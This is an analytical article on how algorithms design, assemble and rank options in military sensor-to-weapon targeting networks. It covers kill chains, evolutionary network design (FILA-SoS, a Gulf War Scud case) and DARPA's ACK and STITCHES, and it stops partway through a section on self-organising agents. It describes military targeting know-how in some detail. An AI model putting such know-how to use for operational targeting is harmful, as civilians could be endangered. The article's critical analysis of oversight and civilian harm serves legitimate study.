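# Decision support and autonomy in algorithm-built networks of sensors and weapons

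## Targeting, weapon networks and the terms of the debate

Armed forces use software to connect sensors, command posts and weapons into targeting networks, so that one unit can attack what another detects. Algorithms do a growing share of the work in these networks. They label and rank objects in sensor data, match weapons to them and, in some research projects, choose which units the network should include. Soldiers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about what to call these networks. Some look like decision support, which is software that advises the people who decide. Others come close to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, and many are hard to classify.

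In a hypothetical strike, a drone films a vehicle on a country road. Recognition software labels the vehicle a rocket launcher and sends the label and position to a command post, where a second program ranks the launcher above eleven other detections and proposes that an artillery battery forty kilometres away fire at it. An officer reads the proposal and approves it.

The officer decided only whether to fire. Recognition software had labelled the shape a rocket launcher, within limits set by the people who trained it. A ranking formula that somebody wrote months earlier had rated the launcher as more important than the other eleven detections. The officer did not choose the battery either, because a person or program had already connected it to this drone and this command post.

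The US Army rehearsed something similar in 2021 in an exercise called Project Convergence. Eshel, in *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs*, describes four programs that ran one after another. Rainmaker connected 15 sensors and 19 weapon systems and translated their data. Prometheus searched the sensor feeds for targets. Firestorm compared each target with the position and status of the available weapons and showed the commander dozens of combinations of sensor, target and weapon. The commander picked one, and a program called SHOT sent the order. Fifteen sensors and 19 weapons allow 285 pairs for any one target, so Firestorm had presumably dropped most of them as unworkable or low-scoring before the commander saw the list. Eshel, writing in the trade press, says the whole sequence took a few seconds. That can hardly include the flight of a shell, but even as a rough guide it leaves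 little time to read dozens of options.

### The kill chain and the targeting cycle

Soldiers call the sequence from detection to attack a kill chain. The metaphor is fairly exact because an interruption at any stage can stop the attack, as Johnson, Green and colleagues explain in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*. American doctrine divides the chain into six steps, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives the inputs and outputs of each.

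To find is to detect something that deserves a closer look. The staff may then treat it as a potential target, discard it, put it on a no-strike list, or keep looking. To fix is to identify the object and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. Knowing the type may not be enough to identify it as hostile. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power think tank, gives the example of the Su-27 fighter, which both allies and adversaries of the United States fly. To track is to keep the target's position matched to its identity as it moves. If a truck disappears under a bridge and two trucks come out, the operators have to fix the target again, and perhaps find it again.

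The step that doctrine calls "target" has the most tasks. Staff check the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). They estimate the damage to civilians and their property, work out which weapons would be effective, and propose options. Someone then chooses an option and approves it. In the engage step, the order goes to the firing unit, which attacks while others keep checking that nothing has changed. In the assess step, staff use sensors to examine the result and consider whether to attack again.

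The Joint Chiefs of Staff list approval of the attack as an output of the "target" step. The Mitchell Institute places the choice of a platform for the target in that step, but puts the decision to attack under "engage". The claim that a human makes the decision is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which one. Johnson and colleagues split the six steps into 28 functions, six of which fall under "target": propose an engagement option, rank the targets, work out the time available, maintain the track, select an attack option, and verify the rules of engagement. An armed force could assign any of these to software and keep the others for people. Software can also classify and identify the object, which happens earlier, under "fix".

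Official assurances tend to concern one point in this sequence, the authorisation to strike. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders distinguish between AI that supports the chain and AI that controls it. According to Defence Industry Europe, a US commander named Cooper said that AI speeds up work that used to take hours or days, while humans keep the final authority to strike. His statement does not establish how much of the earlier identifying, ranking and matching a person did or could have checked.

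The decision to attack can also begin long before any detection. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense the doctrines of several armed forces into a targeting cycle of four phases. In the first, commanders set goals, such as ending the enemy's long-range rocket fire. In the second, staff develop targets by drawing up lists and working out suitable means of attack. In the third, units execute the mission, which includes most of the kill chain. In the fourth, they assess whether the attack worked. The phases overlap and feed back into one another. The decision to use force can originate in any of the first three phases, although force is used only in the third.

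How much happens beforehand depends on the time available. In deliberate targeting, says the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners have time to put a target into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that, as the launcher on the road does. The same text warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. (Details of the doctrine keep changing. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces a revised edition, released on 1 May 2026, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm.)

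A fictional example in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how the early phases of targeting affect the later ones. An army scores residents of a town from 1 to 10 for the likelihood that they belong to the opposing force, and its software classifies anyone at seven or above as a member. A man called Christo scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the classification. The story comes from critics of military AI and is not evidence of how often this happens. But in real systems of this kind, too, whoever sets the threshold contributes to every later attack that relies on it, without knowing the individuals it will classify.

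### From a chain to a web

Each step in a simple kill chain depends on one particular unit, but in a kill web several interchangeable units can do each step, and an attack can take any path that connects them. Suppose a force has 3 sensors, 2 command posts and 4 weapons, all compatible with one another. A path needs one of each, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible paths. Losing a sensor would leave 16 paths, losing a weapon would leave 18, and losing a command post would leave 12. Without sharing, the same nine units could form only two chains, because there are only two command posts.

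Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* gives the general rule that more compatible and connected nodes create more possible paths. The Mitchell Institute points out that units with similar functions may not be interchangeable: an air-to-air radar is the wrong sensor for a target on the ground, and some guided bombs need very accurate coordinates. If two of the four weapons need such coordinates and only one of the three sensors can supply them, those two weapons form only two sensor-weapon pairs. The other two weapons still work with all three sensors, which adds six pairs. With two command posts, the eight pairs give 16 paths instead of 24. The number would be different for another target.

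The network's architecture is the list of units that take part and the links between them. This toy example has 6 possible links from sensors to command posts and 8 from command posts to weapons. Each of the 14 can be present or absent, which makes 2 to the power of 14, or 16,384, possible architectures, many of them useless. With ten times as many units of each kind there would be 1,400 possible links, and nobody could go through the combinations by hand. This is a large part of why armed forces want algorithms to do it. The Mitchell Institute favours kill webs in the long run, but expects them to be complex, hard to manage at the speed of a major war and vulnerable to attacks on their communications. It therefore wants the Air Force to keep aircraft that can complete a kill chain alone.

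Engineers call a network of this kind a system of systems, meaning a set of independently owned and usable systems joined to do what none does alone. The drone can scout without the artillery battery, and the battery can fire at coordinates someone reads out over a radio, but neither can find and destroy a vehicle on a distant road by itself. This makes it awkward to ask whether "the weapon" is autonomous.

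### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision support system is software that describes, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. In the launcher case, a program could describe by flagging the vehicle, predict by estimating that the vehicle will leave within ten minutes, and recommend by proposing the battery. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States word their definitions differently but share these elements. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun note that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

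People make decisions when they use either autonomous weapons or decision support systems, but at different levels of generality. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon decides in advance what it may attack, such as rocket launchers in a certain area for a certain time, and the weapon's sensors and software then select the specific launcher. The user of a decision support system decides whether to attack a particular target. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farm truck for a launcher, it attacks the truck unless something stops it. The same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

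The operator's role is usually described in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only if the operator approves each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless the operator stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, the operator can neither approve nor stop an attack. Under the definition that Blanchard and Bruun use, a weapon that an operator supervises and can override is still an autonomous weapon rather than decision support, as long as it does not need the operator's input to work.

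The same equipment can move between categories. The American Patriot air defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend on configuration, rules of engagement and command, as well as on a system's built-in properties. They add that an officer who is formally in the loop may approve every attack so quickly and passively that the software in effect works as an autonomous weapon. This can result from haste or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

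### What the law asks of the attacker

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians by doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and methods that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The main treaty source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

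People are responsible for these judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Autonomous weapons and decision support differ in when a person makes the judgement and on what information. As Blanchard and Bruun describe it, the user of an autonomous weapon judges before activating it, and the worry is that the judgement will be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. For example, a bus may have turned on to the road. An officer using decision support can judge later, with more current information, but the software has selected and arranged that information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow commanders to make these judgements solely by a mechanistic or numeric process where an attack might kill or injure non-combatants.

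### Three jobs for an algorithm

An algorithm can be used at three different points in a targeting network, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as the same.

An algorithm can design the network beforehand by searching among possible architectures. The search can use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates over many generations. A targeting network whose architecture was produced this way is called an evolved network. No specific target is involved at this stage, and planners can take weeks to examine the proposed design before they connect anything. The design still limits the officer's later options, since she will not be offered a battery that it leaves out.

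Software can also assemble the network during operations by choosing which of the available units and links to use at a given moment. Rainmaker did a modest version of this at Project Convergence. According to Eshel, when the opposing side jammed communications, the program looked for open channels and reconfigured the network to keep sensor data flowing. The Mitchell Institute wants human air battle managers to have the tools and authority to build kill chains in real time. An armed force could require a manager to approve every new link, or it could let the software make the change and show it to the manager afterwards.

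Algorithms can also nominate targets and assign weapons to them. Target nomination is proposing a person or object for attack, before anyone has approved the attack. Weapon-target assignment is choosing which weapon attacks which target. Prometheus and Firestorm did this work in the 2021 exercise, and it is what most people have in mind when they argue about a human in the loop.

An algorithm may support human decisions in one job and replace them in another, even within the same network. Planners might spend a month checking and amending a design that an algorithm produced. The network might then reroute itself under jamming without human approval, while the officer at the command post still has to approve every shot.

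## Designing a weapon network with an evolutionary algorithm

Some researchers search possible architectures with a genetic algorithm, the most common kind of evolutionary algorithm, which combines good candidates and alters them at random. Before the search begins, people write a scoring formula, called the fitness function, which the algorithm uses to select which candidates to keep.

### A network written in ones and zeros

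Each design must be in a form that the algorithm can cut and splice, such as a string of digits. For a drone, a radar, a command post and an artillery battery, the first four digits show, in that order, whether each unit takes part (1) or stays out (0). The next six show which pairs are linked, in the order drone–radar, drone–command post, drone–battery, radar–command post, radar–battery, command post–battery. Ten digits allow 2^10, or 1,024, different strings.

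The string 1011 010001 stands for a network of drone, command post and battery, with the command post linked to both of the others. The string 0111 000101 stands for the same network with the radar in place of the drone. Many strings make little sense because they contain a link to a unit that is not in the network. Only 113 of the 1,024 strings are free of this fault.

Suppose these two strings score well and the algorithm crosses them, joining the first six digits of the drone network to the last four of the radar network. The result, 1011 010101, has a useless link to an absent radar. The algorithm then mutates the string by flipping a few digits at random. If it flips the second digit, the string becomes 1111 010101, and both sensors can reach the battery through the command post. This network would still work after losing either sensor, while each parent would fail if it lost its only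 one. A fitness function that rewards resilience will probably score the new string above its parents, and the algorithm will carry it into the next generation. If the function mainly measures cost, the extra radar may lower the string's score.

Most crossings and mutations are less useful. The method relies on producing many variants with little computation and discarding the bad ones, and it is not guaranteed to find the best design.

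For m units, the string has m digits for the units and m(m − 1)/2 for the links between pairs. Twenty-two units need 22 + 231 = 253 digits, which allow about 1.4 × 10^76 strings. Planners can shrink the search by setting a digit in advance to one to require a unit or link, or to zero to forbid it.

### Hunting Scud launchers with 22 systems

Researchers at Missouri University of Science and Technology and partner institutions built the fullest public example, a set of models called FILA-SoS, with funding from the US Defense Department. Dagli, Enke and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Flexible and Intelligent Learning Architectures for SOS (FILA-SoS)* as a decision-making aid for the manager of a system of systems. Agarwal, Pape and colleagues explain in *Flexible and Intelligent Learning Architectures for SoS (FILA-SoS)* that the department wanted affordable purchases and a quicker way to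 bring in new technology.

In an earlier project report, *An Advanced Computational Approach to System of Systems Analysis & Architecting* (2012), Dagli, Ergin and colleagues argue that a genetic algorithm explores the possible designs more thoroughly than people do, because people tend to start from a few preconceived options. This is plausible for the search through combinations. But people still choose the candidate units, estimate what each can do and write the scoring formula, and their preconceptions can enter at any of those points.

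*A domain independent method to assess system of system meta-architectures* (Pape, 2016), a doctoral thesis, gives the most detailed account. Its main case comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired Scud ballistic missiles from mobile launchers hidden in the western desert. They could come out, fire and hide again within half an hour, a third of the time pre-war intelligence had estimated. Coalition aircraft spotted launchers only 11 times, and in eight of those cases they lost contact before completing an attack. Strike aircraft took about 90 minutes on average to reach a possible target.

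Pape asked whether existing aircraft, satellites and ground stations could have done better if they had been linked differently. His model, which he calls slightly fictionalised, has 22 candidate systems. Six are fighters, three with optical and infrared cameras and three with radar. The others are four remotely piloted aircraft, a U-2 spy plane, a JSTARS radar aircraft, a missile-warning satellite system, three data analysis centres, two control stations and four communication systems. Each has an estimated search performance, a cost for adding links, an operating cost and a development time. Two systems can exchange data only if both have links to the same communication system and that system is included in the network.

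A group of academics, military members and government specialists met weekly for a year and settled on four attributes of a good network. Performance is roughly the area that the network can search, which stands in for the number of launchers found per day. Affordability falls as the cost of building links and operating the systems rises. Flexibility depends on how many different systems can supply each capability, such as radar or data analysis. Robustness depends on how much performance the network would lose if its most valuable member dropped out.

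The formula also assumes that links improve performance in themselves. Each usable link multiplies performance by 1.02, and each unusable one divides it by 1.02. A network with 50 more usable links than unusable ones therefore performs 2.7 times as well as it would without the bonus. Pape also tried much smaller bonuses, down to 0.1 per cent, at which 50 links add only 5 per cent. He reports that the overall pattern of results did not change significantly, although he had to readjust other settings each time he altered the bonus. The 2 per cent bonus is an assumption, and no measurement from the Gulf War case supports it.

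### Turning verbal judgements into a score

The experts described good and bad networks in words, and Pape used fuzzy logic to turn the words into numbers. The grades are unacceptable, marginal, acceptable and "exceeds expectations", on a scale from 1 to 4. In fuzzy logic, a value can belong partly to one grade and partly to the next. For example, the border between marginal and acceptable cost is 85, apparently in millions of dollars, so a network that costs close to that is rated partly marginal and partly acceptable.

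Rules then combine the four grades into one score. One sample rule makes a network unacceptable if any attribute is unacceptable. Another makes a network acceptable if its performance and affordability exceed expectations but its flexibility and robustness are only marginal. In the notes to his program, Pape summarizes the policy as "performance and affordability trump robustness & flexibility". The program blends the results of conflicting rules, so the first rule is probably weaker than a veto.

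Once the scoring was in place, the search was quick. The standard settings were 100 candidates, 50 generations and a 2 per cent chance of flipping each digit, which changes about five of a string's 253 digits on average. An early version produced each generation from roughly the best fifth of the previous one, plus a few weaker candidates for variety. Pape later switched to a lottery that gave higher-scoring candidates better odds and guaranteed a place only to the top one. The change did not seem to affect how fast the search settled.

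Most runs stopped improving after 20 to 30 generations. A larger run, with 300 candidates and 200 generations, was still improving at generation 150. It scored at most 60,000 of the 10^76 possible strings, so Pape claims only to find a good architecture. The output was a single string, drawn as a coloured triangle that shows which systems and links the search chose.

About 30 per cent of the final candidates in that run scored roughly 98 per cent as high as the winner. They may have been near-copies of it, since they shared ancestors. But if they differed in ways that matter to a commander, planners could choose among them using criteria that are not in the formula and give up only about 2 per cent of the score.

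The case shows that the search can raise a score, but it is weak evidence that the chosen network would have found more Scuds. Pape acknowledges that his examples were largely fictional and that he could adjust all the parameters until the search found designs that worked. His Gulf War results include no comparison with a network drawn up by experienced planners, which a sceptical officer would presumably ask for first.

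### A Chinese early-warning network

*Structural Combinatorial of Network Information System of Systems* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2020) also uses this kind of string, for a Chinese military network. The lead author works at the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army in Nanjing, and one co-author works at a defence laboratory of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. The paper cites an early paper from the Missouri project, *Understanding System of Systems Development Using an Agent-Based Wave Model* (Acheson, Pape and colleagues, 2012).

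Zhang and colleagues' example is a strategic early-warning network for intercepting ballistic missiles. It has 22 candidate systems and needs five capabilities, none of which is a weapon: intelligence collection, intelligence processing, intelligence transmission, command coordination, and combined reconnaissance and warning. The scenario assumes an upgrade that extends the detection range from 1,000 to 7,000 kilometres, so the algorithm did not produce that gain. Zhang and colleagues began with ten designs that a system designer had chosen from experience, whereas Pape began with random strings. They set the search to run for 150 generations, and it turned the ten designs into 100 recommended alternatives.

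The fitness function printed in the paper omits cost. Zhang and colleagues name three goals, each with a weight: high performance, low cost and short construction time. But the printed formula is F = w_p P + w_d D, where P is performance and D relates to time. If the program used this formula, it did not favor a cheap network over an expensive one, as long as both kept within the budget limits that the paper sets separately.

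The time term has a problem too. The paper uses D for construction time, and a higher F is better, so the formula as written rewards slow construction. Zhang and colleagues had already converted the time goal into a quantity that rises as construction gets faster, and they presumably meant to use that instead. The missing cost term may be a similar slip. Without the program, it is hard to tell a printing error from a real omission, and the two would produce different networks.

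Other details are also inconsistent. The paper gives the number of possible networks as 2^(m(m + 1)), which would be 2^506 for 22 systems, but then equates this with the correct figure, 2^253. The ten sample strings are far shorter than 253 digits and appear to describe networks of ten systems. In nearly all of them, the share of ones among the first ten digits matches the participation rate printed beside the string.

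The manuscript's header lists KDD, a major data-mining conference, in August 2020. Authors fill in such headers themselves from a template, so the header does not establish that the conference accepted the paper, and it is safer to treat the manuscript as unreviewed. It shows that researchers at a Chinese military university were interested in the method. It provides very little evidence of how well the method works, and none about whether the Chinese armed forces use it.

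### An American fires network

Neither of these networks was mainly about choosing weapons. Lesinski et al. (2016), in *A Fuzzy Genetic Algorithm Approach to Generate and Assess Meta-Architectures*, came closer with a hypothetical network for non-line-of-sight fires, meaning weapons such as long-range artillery whose crews cannot see their targets. They kept Pape's four attributes and added reliability. As in Pape's thesis, a fuzzy scorer rated each combination of existing systems and a genetic algorithm searched for better ones.

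Lesinski et al. then compared the results with the Future Combat System, a US military programme that relied on new equipment. The evolved networks matched its performance without requiring the military to buy any new systems, which they say could save billions of dollars. This would be a strong argument for the method if the result held outside the model. But that depends on old systems working together as well as the model assumes, and integrating equipment of different ages might be expected to cause problems.

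### How values enter through the score

A much simpler formula than Pape's is enough to show how the scoring decides between networks. Let performance and cost run from 0 to 1, and let

score = w × performance + (1 − w) × (1 − cost),

where w is the weight on performance. Network X performs at 0.9 and costs 0.8. Network Y performs at 0.7 and costs 0.3.

| Weight on performance (w) | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
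| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 | Y |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.70 | X |

X and Y score equally when w is 5/7, or about 0.71. Both networks are the same in the two rows, so whoever sets w above or below 0.71 chooses between them, perhaps without having seen either. With 10^76 candidates, nobody can foresee which network a given weight will favour, so the person who sets it is responsible for a general preference and finds out later which network that preference favours.

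In Zhang and colleagues' method, experts propose a range for each weight, and the decision-makers pick a value within it from their knowledge and experience. The weights can change with the combat mission. A staff that expects war within a year might put most of the weight on construction time, and the same program would then recommend a different network.

The thresholds in a fuzzy scorer have a similar effect, and they are less conspicuous. One of Pape's other cases is a Coast Guard search-and-rescue network off Alaska with 29 candidate systems. In a trial batch of designs, none scored above 2.6 out of 4. Pape then relaxed the limit on how much performance a network may lose when one member drops out, and many designs scored around 3.6, although the boats and helicopters were no better than before. Pape rightly notes that in a real project the stakeholders would have to agree to such a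 change, but a commander who saw only the final 3.6 would not know that the limit had been relaxed.

The definition of flexibility can also affect how much a network leaves to software. In a sample grading table, Acheson and colleagues grade flexibility partly by the share of key functions that software performs. A share below a quarter is "unacceptable", and one between half and three quarters is "acceptable". The alternative to software was presumably hardware at least as much as people. Still, a search that used this table would tend to favour networks that leave more to software, even though nobody had set out to decide how much a machine should do. Pape's thesis instead defines flexibility by the number of systems that can supply each capability.

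### Civilian harm

None of these fitness functions has a term for harm to civilians. The omission is clearest in the Gulf War case. Pape notes that Bedouin herders, their families and some 100,000 vehicles in the desert made the launchers harder to find. His list of stakeholders includes contractors, Congress and even the enemy forces, but not the herders.

In a companion case about peacekeeping, the stakeholders do include the local population, and the candidate systems include Apache attack helicopters and artillery. But the case uses the same four attributes as before, scored by the same rules with adjusted thresholds, so the score still does not include civilian safety.

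An earlier and more detailed performance model for the Gulf War case included time for the analysis centres to confirm that a target was valid and outside any restricted area, but only as a delay before the attack. The model did not count the mistakes that this check would prevent, so a search based on it would have favoured faster checks but not better ones. Pape dropped the model because most reviewers found its details too arcane.

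Leaving civilian harm out of a score gives it a weight of zero. In the earlier comparison with w at 0.8, X leads Y by 0.06. If X uses less precise weapons and has an expected harm of 0.3, against 0.1 for Y, then subtracting h times the expected harm from each score puts Y ahead once h exceeds 0.3. A planner who gives harm more weight than that should prefer Y, but the original formula recommends X.

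A reasonable reply is that the number of civilians a network harms depends on where commanders use it and what they attack, which planners don't know in advance. The law also requires a judgement about each attack, which no design score can replace. And a bad estimate could be worse than none if it made a dangerous network look acceptable. Pape makes a related point about air traffic control. He thinks a rough safety model would probably discredit the whole method and only a detailed, validated one would do, and he says his modular design could in theory accept such a model.

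But the design affects harm in ways that planners can foresee. An officer cannot independently confirm a target if the network has only one kind of sensor, or choose a small blast if all its weapons have large ones. Planners could deal with this without putting a price on civilian lives by fixing some digits in advance, for example to require a second type of sensor and its link to the command post. The search would then exclude any network without them, however cheap.

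### From a winning string to a working network

The search produces a proposal, because in the kind of system of systems the Missouri group studied, the manager has some money and influence but cannot order the owners of the individual systems to join. The winning string lists the links each owner is asked to develop. The owners then negotiate over money, performance and deadlines, and an owner may refuse or offer more than the manager asked for. In a real project people would do the negotiating, but Dagli and colleagues simulated this stage too, with cooperative owners, self-interested owners and owners in between.

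The finished network can therefore differ considerably from the one that evolved. If the owner of a communication system declines to provide it, every link that depended on it may become unusable. Planners can put the negotiated list back into the formula to see how much the score has dropped. The design specifies only what should be available, and units may still have to regroup in combat or do without a member that is under repair.

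Pape suggests checking the proposed design by flipping a few digits by hand to see whether the score improves, changing the input data to see whether the design responds sensibly, and asking the stakeholders whether they agree with the result. The first two checks can expose a faulty search or a programming error, but they use the same fitness function as the search, so they cannot reveal that it omits something important. Only the stakeholders can identify such an omission, and only if the right ones are consulted.

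An evolutionary algorithm can also set how machines behave. In *Optimisation of Air-Ground Swarm Teaming for Target Search, using Differential Evolution*, Tang, Leu and Yang (2019) evolved nine numbers that control a simulated swarm of drones and ground vehicles, including the drones' speed and how strongly they follow one another. They scored each set of numbers by a weighted sum of targets reached and how well the ground vehicles stayed connected. The simulation had no weapons, and a target was just a place to reach, such as the position of a disaster survivor. The nine numbers steer the vehicles directly, from moment to moment and without negotiation, whereas a FILA-SoS string has no effect until people act on it.

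In Pape's thesis, the closest FILA-SoS came to a real military network was a large training programme that combined live and simulated forces. The Army and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, supplied proprietary data on 111 systems with 74 capabilities. Encoding a design of that size takes a string of 6,216 digits. Pape says his program runs in seconds to minutes on a good desktop computer. He called the exercise a validation, and it showed that the method could handle a problem of this size and return a sensible-looking design, which tended to leave out expensive systems whose capabilities others could supply. It did not show that the resulting network trained soldiers better. Outside defence, Dagli et al., in *Computational Intelligence Approach To SoS Architecting And Analysis*, applied the same approach to the supply of donor kidneys and to cybersecurity.

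No public source appears to document an armed force using an evolved targeting network in operations, but this is only weak evidence that none has done so. Armed forces seldom publish how they design such networks, and a contractor might run a genetic algorithm as one step in a long study and never mention it. An observer also could not tell from the finished network how it was designed, since a list of units and links looks the same whether an algorithm or people produced it.

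## Assembling the network and assigning weapons during operations

In combat, the enemy destroys or jams some of a network's units, and others are busy elsewhere. Staff then have minutes to work out which remaining units can deal with a target and, if there are several targets, how to divide the weapons among them. Researchers have built software for both tasks.

### A marketplace for sensors and weapons

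Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) is a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces. According to DARPA's *ACK*, a commander who needs help from another service faces three difficulties. She knows little about what the other services have available. They have their own missions, so it is hard to judge whether helping her is worth neglecting those missions. If several combinations of units would work, she also needs a quick way to compare them.

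ACK is modeled on online commerce, with the commander as the customer and units that have a sensor, a weapon or some other capacity to spare as the suppliers. The commander describes the effect she wants, and software called a "Virtual Liaison" responds with an offer on a supplier's behalf. The program combines offers into possible kill chains, compares them and returns recommendations, from which she selects one. Tim Grayson, who ran the responsible DARPA office, said in 2020 that an available unit "raises its hand", C4ISRNET reported. The aim was to find an option good enough for the task, which is easier than finding the best one.

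DARPA has not published ACK's scoring formula, but an invented one can illustrate what such a market needs. In this example, a bid's score is ten times its probability of success, minus a penalty that the owner sets for diverting the unit from other work.

| Bid | Probability of success | Owner's price | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter aircraft | 0.9 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Artillery battery | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
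| Missile from a ship | 0.85 | 2 | 6.5 |

The ship's missile scores highest. If the navy is running short of missiles and raises the penalty for using one to 4, the missile's score drops to 4.5 and the artillery ranks first, although it is more likely to miss. The commander still chooses the weapon, but a naval staff officer has changed the recommendation, perhaps hours earlier and without knowing about this target.

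The defence company BAE Systems wrote software for ACK under a first contract worth about $3.1 million. Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* reports that during a live exercise the software tracked the progress of planned tasks and generated options for inserting new ones. The software could fit a new target into a plan with hundreds of missions in a fraction of a second. The article reads like a company announcement and gives no measure of the new plans' quality.

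### What a commander can judge about a secret method

DARPA wants suppliers in this market to be able to offer an effect without revealing how they will achieve it, so that a service can lend out a secret capability without exposing it. Discussing an aircraft that helps the army, Grayson said, "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care." A separate DARPA programme was to plan the aircraft's route through the airspace, so his remark did not mean that the route would go unplanned. But the secrecy does limit what the commander can approve.

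Suppose the top bid offers to put a rocket launcher out of action by 14.20 with a probability of 0.85, and a farmhouse stands nearby. The commander can judge whether the launcher is worth attacking, whether 14.20 is soon enough and whether the odds are acceptable. She cannot estimate the danger to the people in the farmhouse or tell whether a less harmful method would work, because she does not know whether the supplier would use a large bomb, a small missile or a cyberattack. The duties of proportionality and precaution require someone to consider both the danger and the alternatives.

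The supplier knows the weapon but may know nothing about the farmhouse. Each side could easily assume that the other has made the legal judgement. A bid could state the expected blast radius or civilian harm without naming the weapon, or an officer with access to both sets of facts could review the bid. Either solution would depend on what bids must contain. DARPA describes the language for bids as still under investigation, and mentions processing, bandwidth and market size among the open questions, but not civilian harm.

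### From the commander's selection to the fighters

The US Air Force used ACK in a live demonstration from 31 August to 4 September 2020. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes one scenario, in which cruise missiles were approaching and an air commander had to respond quickly. ACK analysed thousands of options and recommended a set of units and a "play", meaning a way of commanding them. After the commander selected the play, the software sent it to an incident management program and a fire control system. Automated messages then scrambled fighters to intercept the missiles.

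The recommendation became an order when the commander selected it. Every later step that DARPA describes happened between machines, so a small software change could probably have sent the top-ranked play without waiting for her. The pilots presumably still had to decide whether to fire, a second check that a network of uncrewed interceptors would not have.

DARPA was announcing a success, and its account leaves out most of what an evaluator would want to know, including how many plays the commander saw, how long she had to compare them, and how well a staff without ACK would have done.

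### Translating between machines

Another DARPA tool, STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems), allowed the systems in the demonstration to exchange messages. It generates software that translates between systems built without a common format.

*STITCHES* (Fortunato, 2016) gives a simple example with a sensor, a tracker and a display that record time differently. The tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and the display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Engineers have written these two conversions and their reverses, but none between the tracker and the display. The tool treats the formats as points on a graph and the conversions as links, and searches for a path from the tracker to the display. It finds one through the sensor, which adds 17 and then subtracts 36, and generates code for the whole chain.

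The saving grows with the number of systems. Direct translation between every pair of 20 systems would need conversions for 190 pairs, but 19 are enough if each new system is linked to one already on the graph.

People still decide which systems to connect. An engineer lists the members of the network and every connection between them, and STITCHES determines how to carry the messages. Fortunato estimates that it takes days to prepare each version of a system and hours to create a new network. That is very fast for military procurement but slow for a commander facing incoming missiles, so staff would have to prepare most links in advance.

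Approval matters at the stage when the engineer writes the list. If a program like ACK wrote the list and STITCHES built the connections with no human review, a proposed network would become a working one automatically. The software would have determined whose detections could reach which weapons, although it would not yet have attacked anything.

A translation can also lose information. In another of Fortunato's examples, engineers replace a radar with a newer model that records a more detailed signature of each object. The new radar can immediately take the old one's place anywhere in the network, but a tracker that expects the old format does not receive the signature. Such detail could help distinguish one type of vehicle or aircraft from another. An officer looking at the resulting track might not know that the radar had collected more than the track shows.

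STITCHES went into service. Defense Daily reports that it passed from DARPA to an Air Force programme at an exercise in July 2021. According to Inside Defense's *STITCHES transition to 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing*, the Air Force soon handed it to an electronic warfare unit, whose commander presented the handover as a way to get new technology across the usual gap between research and use. In *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities*, Carkhuff describes how the unit later tested the tool in flight in Arizona. Work on it seems set to continue, as the contract database Federal Compass lists a September 2025 award that runs until 2030 and is worth up to $17.7 million, although the database shows only $25,000 committed.

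What happened to ACK is less clear. BAE received a second contract, for $6.5 million, as a step towards a full-scale demonstration in realistic conditions, but there seems to be no public report that the demonstration took place. DARPA still describes the programme in the present tense, but the description is probably old, since C4ISRNET quoted almost the same wording in June 2020. The work may have ended, or continued in secret or under another name.

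### Agents that organise themselves

Zhao, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Zhou, of the company Quantum Intelligence, propose a kill web in which each software agent learns from its own data, exchanges information with a list of peers and acts to increase its own value (Zhao and Zhou, 2026). The design would need neither a central market nor an engineer's list. Using mathematics from quantum mechanics, they argue that the whole group then settles into the best arrangement, but their worked example is a small numerical exercise.

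The network has ten elements: one for command, two sensors, three platforms and four weapons. A ten-by-ten matrix records how strongly each pair works together, and a second matrix of zeros and ones sets which pairs are allowed to work together. In each round, the program keeps 30 per cent of the old weights and adds 70 per cent of a new pattern, restricted to the allowed pairs. Zhao and Zhou ran the program for 500 rounds.

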